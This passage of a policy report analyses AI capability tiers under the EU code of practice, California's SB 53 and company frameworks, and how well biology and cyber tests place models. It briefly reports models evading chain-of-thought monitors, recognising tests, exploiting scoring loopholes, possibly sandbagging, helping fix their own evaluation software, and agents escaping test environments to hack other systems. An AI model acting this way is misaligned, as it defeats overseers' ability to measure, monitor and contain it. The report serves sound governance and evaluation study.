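The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act has no revenue test. The version of Heron trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which fell below the American threshold, would be well over the European one.

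A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52 of the Act, it can argue at the same time that its model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it, among other things, and advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a small distilled model that falls outside the American laws.

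So the EU uses compute roughly as *The California Report* recommends, as a first filter that a regulator can correct. The experts who led the drafting of the code worry that the filter will soon catch too many models. Their statement appears with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's section on systemic risk. They wrote that section for about 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capability, and give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

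### What the code requires of a tier

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it leaves the method open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory has met its legal obligations.

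Each signatory must write a framework, which has to define systemic risk tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must meet three conditions:

- The company defines them in terms of what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
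- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

A company can use different criteria for other systemic risks it identifies, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, if tiers don't suit them.

The code requires at least one tier that the company's models haven't reached, so when a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to write another. Anthropic once made a similar promise and dropped it in March 2025. The code goes further than that promise because the company's framework must also describe in broad terms which safeguards each tier would need and estimate when the company will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. But because one unreached tier is enough, a company could comply with a single threshold per risk instead of a series of rising tiers.

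When the company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin for improvements after testing, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. In Heron's trial, the estimated uplift of 20 percentage points put the model in tier 2, but the confidence interval reached 43 points, just inside tier 3. A company whose margin covered the whole interval would have to treat Heron as a tier 3 model, while one that added only 10 points would leave it in tier 2. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but sets no figure.

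The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it is. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company also decides how tiers and safeguards affect this judgement, so reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. But it must justify why its method keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

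CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies choose how much risk to accept, but argues that writing tiers in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also treats the tiers as a form of pre-commitment. Both are right about the purpose, but companies can change their tiers more easily than this suggests. Under the code, a company can revise its framework if it records how and why, and it has five business days after approving the new version to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Google redefined its alert threshold for weapons between two models in 2025, and a signatory could make a similar change under the code, which mainly ensures that a regulator sees the explanation.

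The code's evidence requirements are more impressive than its rules on tiers. Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has to send the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and compare the risk when safeguards are in place with what the model could do at full strength. The signatory must also include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why it used none. It generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

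This is close to a safety case, and the code requires it for nearly every covered model, whatever its tier. A signatory should make its documentation more detailed as the risk rises, but the code does not set a higher standard of proof for each tier. Most of the assurance is therefore required once a model meets the legal trigger, and the tiers help the company organise its argument.

### What the state laws require

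Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The developer may use several tiers but is not required to. The New York and Illinois laws also require large developers to describe how they set their thresholds.

| | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
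|---|---|---|
| Who must define thresholds | Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Minimum number | One unreached tier for each of four risks | No stated minimum |
| Form | Measurable and based on capabilities | The developer's choice |
| Safety margin | Required, with no set size | Not required |
| Condition for release | The developer judges the risks acceptable and justifies this | The developer follows its own framework |
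| Who receives the framework | The AI Office, without redactions; the public may get a summary | The public, with permitted redactions |

California's legislature considered requiring slightly more. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds and to document their response. That explicit duty would have been easier to enforce than the enacted law, which requires only a summary of the risk assessments and their results.

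The requirements are thin partly because of which proposals passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Legislators required developers to have thresholds but didn't specify what makes a threshold good.

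A framework can have a section for everything the law lists and still manage risk poorly. A company with no framework can borrow the structure of METR's (2025) sample, which has example wording and blanks to fill in and is based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it does not consider the sample state of the art or believe that the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

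### What the companies filed

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for legal compliance and kept their older policies as voluntary ones. Google apparently uses a single framework for both purposes. California can fine a company for failing to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53. That duty does not seem to cover promises that appear only in a voluntary policy, although a false statement about catastrophic risk can break the law wherever the company makes it.

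Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and has a tiered system for evaluating what models can do.

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. The compliance framework, as Anthropic had announced it, therefore covered more kinds of danger than the new voluntary policy. It also used tiers, although Anthropic was about to give up most of the tiers in its voluntary policy.

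The separation also limits what the law protects. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that SB 53 would ensure that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". When it dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, it publicly explained the change at length. But SB 53 did not require that explanation if the commitment appeared only in the voluntary policy.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's full framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Tier 1 describes models with little or no dangerous uplift, while Tiers 2 and 3 for weapons and cyber offence closely follow the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy. The two documents differ more in other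 respects:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for AI self-improvement only | Tiers that also cover deception and evading monitors |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without tiers |
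| Response at the top level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | The same test as at lower tiers: do not deploy unless the remaining risk is acceptable |

OpenAI adopted the law's much lower threshold for severe harm but hardly changed its capability levels. This is odd because if severe harm means contributing to 51 deaths instead of several thousand, one would expect models to reach the corresponding tier sooner. OpenAI may believe that the same abilities lead to both levels of harm, but it does not explain its reasoning.

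The tiers for loss of control are a real addition. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs complex tasks about as well as an expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests, so its classification could depend on how often a model must evade detection to count as doing so "reliably". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It also describes its thresholds as measurable, although the tiers contain no test scores and the final decision rests on "a holistic judgment".

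OpenAI's public text appears to fall short of the EU code in several places. The code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI lists none and argues that monitoring after release may manage the risk better. OpenAI also doesn't link particular safeguards to each tier or estimate when its models will reach the next one. The full version that the AI Office receives may include all of this, since the code allows a company to remove sensitive material from the public summary. In California, though, the public version is the framework, so the attorney general has nothing more detailed to enforce.

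Astra also created a new problem by reaching Critical, a level defined almost identically to Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest published tier. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, its framework lacks the unreached tier for cyber offence that the code requires. The rule exists to prevent this situation, so whether the Commission insists on a new tier will be a good test of how seriously it takes the rule.

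The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* cautiously welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document, and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need one either. With one framework, the public does not have to work out which promises are legally binding. Google's single Critical level for cybersecurity also satisfies the code as long as the model has not reached that level.

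### Does the threat of a fine make tiers weaker?

If a company can face a fine for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose the company behind Heron is deciding when to require live filters on biology questions. It could write its threshold in three ways:

- **"More than 10 points of uplift in our trial."** Heron scored 20, so the company needs the filters. If it releases Heron without them, the attorney general can prove the violation from the company's own published results.
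- **"Meaningful uplift."** The company can argue that 20 points, with such a wide margin of error, is not meaningful.
- **"More than 60 points of uplift in our trial."** Heron is nowhere near the threshold, and the company owes nothing.

All three would apparently satisfy SB 53. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second or third, even though the first protects the public best. Anthropic's old policy already discouraged the company from declaring a threshold crossed, and a fine adds a reason not to write a clear threshold.

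The EU code makes both kinds of evasion harder. "Meaningful uplift" on its own is hardly measurable. The 60-point threshold is measurable, and a distant tier is the easiest way to satisfy the rule about unreached tiers. But the company would have to justify why a model with 59 points of uplift needs no filters and estimate when it expects to pass 60. If it estimated ten years, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for a nearer tier.

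The law also works differently in the EU, where the offence is failing to meet the Act's obligations, including the duty to reduce systemic risk. A company's departure from its own framework is mainly evidence of that failure. A vague framework therefore does not protect a company in the same way, because it makes compliance harder to demonstrate. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the three states.

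Company frameworks were vague before these fines existed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. The scoring involved judgement, and it measured whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Still, Stelling and colleagues show that a company could score 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness.

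The three companies' conduct since SB 53 passed only partly supports the worry. OpenAI kept its thresholds for weapons and cyber offence almost unchanged in its compliance document, but left out the requirement to halt development. Google added thresholds and raised its recommended security in April 2026, even though its framework apparently has legal force in California. However, Google can still accept weaker security than it recommends. So far, the incentive seems to affect what companies promise to do when a model crosses a threshold more than where they set the threshold. Three companies are not much evidence, and OpenAI may have omitted the halt simply because no law required it.

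Publication discourages weak thresholds, because customers, journalists and competitors can see them. Without it, nobody could have compared OpenAI's two documents or scored the twelve frameworks. The EU code adds some pressure by requiring each framework to be at least "state of the art", so one company's stronger tiers could raise what the AI Office expects of others. But that standard depends partly on industry practice, so if every company writes weak tiers, the best of them may still look adequate. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies judge their own risk relative to their competitors', which could lower everyone's standards together.

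The compliance audits in Illinois will make it harder for companies to ignore a clear promise, which may give them another reason to avoid making one. An audit would counter that incentive only if the auditor could also criticise the tiers.

### Enforcement so far

The strongest check is a regulator that can reject a company's reasoning, and only the EU has one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

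The AI Office needs enough staff to use its power. When the code came out, its lead drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to reach 200. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. Without such people, the office would struggle to tell a reasonable tier from one that a company had set far above its models' current capabilities for its own convenience.

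New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over a company's framework. The Commission may act first. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that some lawyers believe a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. The cases would concern how the companies contained their models, so they might do little to settle where a company may place its tiers.

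## Can tests tell one capability tier from the next?

Tests can often show that one model is more capable than another, but they are much worse at showing which side of a threshold a model is on, which is what assigning a tier requires. In biology, even the best trials have had too few participants, or too few successes, to place a model between two neighbouring thresholds. To assess AI research ability, Anthropic ended up relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Cybersecurity tests separate models best, but the strongest models soon solve nearly everything in them.

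### Ruling out and ruling in

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test is easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it has to be much closer to the real task. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without the model.

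Passing a rule-out test is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 95% of dangerous models would pass a biology quiz, but so would 60% of harmless ones. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is dangerous. Failing the quiz would lower that estimate to about 11%, while passing would raise it only to about 61%. Now suppose models improve until 90% of harmless ones pass too. A pass would then raise the estimate only from 50% to about 51%, and so few models would fail that the quiz would rarely provide evidence of safety.

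Developers call a test "saturated" when models score so well that it no longer tells them much. Anthropic had already reached this point with one set of virology questions, on which even an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, beat the average expert. Its other biology tests gave mixed results for the two models it was about to release:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
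|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial: planning how to acquire a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
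| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above | Above |

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. Opus 4 was probably the more dangerous model, since it did better on most of these tests and outside experts found it more helpful. But Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in marks on both long tasks, and Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation in that range. The company placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold by weighing all the evidence together, not because it scored below the rule-out marks.

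### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

The uplift trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53.

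That ratio was below 2.8, within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was the right conclusion from such a small trial. Even if ±13% is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6.

The trial also could not have shown that a model met the 5× threshold, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score would have been only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. Every participant made at least one critical error, and Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into uplift in the real world.

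Most other developers had published nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and found a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a company gives 20 people a model and another 20 only the internet. Ten succeed with the model and five without it, so the success ratio is 2.0. The usual approximate interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

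√(1/10 − 1/20 + 1/5 − 1/20) ≈ 0.447

Multiplying the standard error of the log ratio by 1.96 gives 0.877, and e^0.877 is about 2.4. Dividing the ratio of 2.0 by 2.4 gives the lower end of the 95% interval, about 0.8, and multiplying it by 2.4 gives the upper end, about 4.8. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 1.3 to 3.1.

The next table compares these intervals with Anthropic's two thresholds and with a ratio of 1, which would mean the model gives no help. Anthropic applied its thresholds to average scores, not success rates, so they are only plausible boundaries between tiers here.

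| People in each group | 95% interval | Shows some uplift (above 1)? | Shows uplift below 2.8? | Shows uplift below 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 to 4.8 | No | No | Yes, narrowly |
| 80 | 1.3 to 3.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 160 | 1.5 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 20 people in each group, the company can say only that the model is probably below the highest boundary. With 80, it can also say that the model helps, but it needs about 140 to tell whether the model belongs above or below the boundary at 2.8. If the company moved that boundary to 2.5, it would need about 310, because the number of people rises steeply as the interval narrows. Halving the interval's width on a logarithmic scale takes four times as many people. The number of people needed therefore limits how many tiers a ladder can usefully have.

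### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

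Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The success ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people succeeded, this interval is proportionally wider than the one for 20 people per group in the invented trial, even though these groups were almost four times as large. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

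Partial results suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the internet group got through the step, and 69% of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

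The top of that interval is just below Anthropic's 2.8, but this does not show that the models were below Anthropic's threshold, because the laboratory trial measured success at individual tasks and Anthropic's trial measured the quality of written plans. The laboratory researchers also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Some participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

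Models appear to help novices much more in tests on a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had asked whether tests like these capture the danger of amateurs making weapons. The laboratory trial suggests that they can overstate it, at least for novices. A company whose threshold is "significant help" could therefore place the same model above or below it, depending on whether it tests people on a computer or in a laboratory.

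### The "zone of ambiguity"

Laboratory trials also take too long. A developer that waited for the results would learn about a model it had already replaced. During the last 16 days of the eight-week trial, participants gained access to two new models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

Quick tests could no longer settle how dangerous Anthropic's models were. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available before it ended. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

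Repeating a trial on each new model does not necessarily help tell capability tiers apart. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each protocol, and fewer failures indicated a more dangerous model.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
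|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

On these figures, Opus 4.6 was less helpful than its predecessor, although it did better across Anthropic's other biology tasks. But the less time people had, the more they failed, so the results may reflect the deadlines more than the models. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of the variation in results.

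Anthropic also lowered its threshold between rounds. It had previously said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning sign, and Opus 4.5 came within about one failure of that. For Opus 4.6, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulties people would meet in a laboratory. No model had crossed either threshold, so the change did not affect any classification, but it made a future warning less likely.

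### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 on AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule this out. In one, the model had to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 sped the code up 427-fold with an experimental set of supporting tools and 190-fold with the standard set.

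These tests no longer helped to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees. It asked whether the model would, more likely than not, be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their area after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more worrying answers. It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it counted the final result as none out of 16.

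METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February report, finds serious problems with this survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at zero would have given the same answer. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide on ASL-4. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, which could also have biased the result, though METR had no reason to think that the company applied strong pressure. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up.

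METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. This is good evidence, but Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it had to decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic understandably found the assessment more subjective than it wanted, because it had set no pass mark for the survey. It expected a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" but did not say how many, so five out of 16 might have qualified. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thinks the system for deciding this has broken down. He adds that every other company's system is worse.

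The doubt made little practical difference to Anthropic in this case, because ASL-3 security was already in place and the sabotage risk report it had promised covered the threshold's other requirement.

### Cybersecurity tests separate models better

A company can run a hacking test many times without recruiting anyone, and software can often check whether the attack worked. Developers and governments can therefore compare neighbouring models more precisely than they can in biology. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, Astra solved 38% of challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

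Results from a small number of attempts can still mislead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One range involves a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI's experts estimate would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. With ten attempts each, the 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so these scores alone cannot show that the later version was better. The later version also completed a second range that no model had solved before, which is stronger evidence that it was better.

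AISI also estimates how long a task a model can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. By May 2026 this method was reaching its limit. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't tell how far beyond the scale the model was. AISI could estimate a figure only because it limited how much text models could process on each task, which made them look weaker than they were.

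Saturated tests can also hide a real difference between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Newer, harder tests revealed this gap. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on tests where both scored near the maximum, and partly because some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview.

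Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting known flaws, but not that it was much better at finding new ones. In May 2026, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to look for flaws, so the increase may be due more to the amount of searching than to the model's skill. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. This uncertainty matters for tiers because the first test for OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to both find and exploit unknown flaws.

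The clearest result is also the most recent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both Astra models broke into a better-defended network in every completed run, while Sol never did. OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical, so the test separates models that the company had placed in adjacent tiers. But it does not show where the boundary between those tiers lies, because nobody has said what score would make a model Critical. It also does not separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, since both succeeded in every completed run.

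### Errors that larger samples do not fix

More participants and more attempts reduce random error, but not errors that push results in one direction. The most common of these is weak elicitation, or failing to bring out everything a model can do. In the code-speeding test, for example, better tools more than doubled Opus 4.6's result. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expected them to do better with more.

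Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in scoring, and warn that developers could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. A model that deliberately did badly would look the same as one that lacked the ability. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6, and it raised the concern that this could let a misaligned model influence its own results. The company did not believe this had created a significant risk.

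Other errors make models look too capable. Anthropic found that Opus 4 could do well on some computational biology tasks by looking up published answers or remembering them from training. An inflated score may lead a company to apply safeguards it does not need. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are more dangerous, because they can lead a company to rule out a capability that the model has. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety only if the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance.

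### When precaution becomes routine

One reply is that a company doesn't need to know which side of a threshold its model is on, because it can apply the stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule the danger out. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies did this in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI used the same reasoning about Astra in August 2026.

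The reply is sound for a single decision. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of being above the threshold, safeguards are worth applying whenever the harm they would prevent in that case is more than ten times their cost. Filters on a narrow set of biology questions easily meet this condition when the harm is a biological weapon that could kill thousands of people.

When a company puts every new model in a tier as a precaution, the tier no longer sorts models by danger. The classification also becomes less persuasive to outsiders, as Anthropic found, because failing to rule out danger is a much weaker argument than showing that a model is dangerous. And a company that already applies the safeguards has less reason to pay for a large trial, since the result would rarely change what it does. OpenAI, for instance, still applies its High level in biology as a precaution.

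A precautionary rule for doubtful cases is hardest to follow at the next threshold up. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it also had to decide whether the model had reached CBRN-4, its threshold for substantially helping a state's weapons programme. It said that the evidence against this was less clear than it would have liked and that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty". Anthropic had applied its rule for doubtful cases to treat Opus 4 as above a threshold when the safeguards were ready, but it decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached CBRN-4. The experts' protocols still contained many critical failures, so the company may well have been right. But treating the model as above CBRN-4 would probably have required ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had never defined.

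## Should safeguards be fixed in advance or argued for after the trigger?

Anthropic had no ASL-4 safeguards to apply to Opus 4.6. A company can avoid that position by specifying each tier's safeguards long before any model needs them. Or it can leave them unspecified and argue, once a model crosses the threshold, that the safeguards it has chosen are good enough. But lists of safeguards go out of date, and a company can shape its argument to justify a release. A better rule probably fixes the test that safeguards must pass and who judges the result, and lets the developer choose the safeguards.

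### Rules, standards and their costs

Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because the legislature decides beforehand how fast is too fast. A ban on dangerous driving is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver broke it. (An assurance standard, despite its name, can take either form.)

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards mainly by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, since someone has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people must work out what it requires of them and an adjudicator must then decide each case. Rules are therefore the better choice when many similar cases arise. Standards suit rare and varied cases, where a legislature would have to work out answers in advance that might never be needed.

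Suppose a detailed list of safeguards costs $20 million to research and write, and $0.5 million to apply to each model. A one-line standard costs $2 million to write, but $3 million per model to argue and review. For n models, the totals in millions of dollars are:

- list: 20 + 0.5n
- standard: 2 + 3n

The totals are equal at n = 18 ÷ 2.5 = 7.2, so the list becomes cheaper with the eighth model. But n counts only the models that the list covers before someone has to rewrite it. If new research makes the list obsolete after four models, it will have cost $22 million, compared with $14 million for the standard.

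Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than with a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is is separate from when its content is decided. A framework with many capability tiers is still a set of standards rather than rules if each tier requires only "acceptable" risk. Google DeepMind's framework consists mostly of such standards, while Anthropic's 2023 policy had fewer tiers and more rules.

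### Do frontier models fit the theory?

Models rarely take a company to a new threshold for the first time. Claude Opus 4 was the only model to take Anthropic up a level, and Astra was the first that OpenAI placed at Critical. The two cases had little in common, so by Kaplow's reasoning they called for a standard. Later models at the same level are more numerous and more alike, and a company can reuse most of its safeguards. It may therefore be better to apply a standard to the first model that crosses a threshold and a rule to later ones.

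Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for regulators in *From Principles to Rules*. Their "principles" are roughly Kaplow's standards, and they treat the choice between principles and rules as a spectrum. They argue that a requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. Capability thresholds and their safeguards met neither condition in 2024, when experts disagreed widely about which measures suited which dangers. Schuett and colleagues would therefore start with a broad duty, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and add rules as good practice emerges. A few rules could be introduced immediately, such as what information a developer must report about its models.

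There is now less reason to keep the requirements for known biological weapons vague, because Anthropic has run its ASL-3 protections for a year and a half. There is still good reason to keep the requirements for automated AI research vague.

The theory fits frontier AI less well when it comes to who judges. An adjudicator decides what a standard requires, so a standard works only if the adjudicator is competent and people can roughly predict the decision. Courts build up precedents that make their decisions easier to predict, but frontier AI has almost none, and the company usually decides its own case. Courts also judge past conduct, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. Requiring a safety case before release fixes the timing but still leaves the company as the judge.

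Schuett and colleagues recommend principles only in combination with close oversight. Regulators would need the power to investigate companies and correct their practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, one of which is that regulators can assess a company's safeguards more easily than they can write detailed rules. If an assumption is wrong, Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better. The assumption about regulators is plausible, but it supports using principles only where a regulator assesses safeguards. In California no official decides whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so the argument for not specifying them in advance is weaker there than in the EU.

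### Writing the safeguards early

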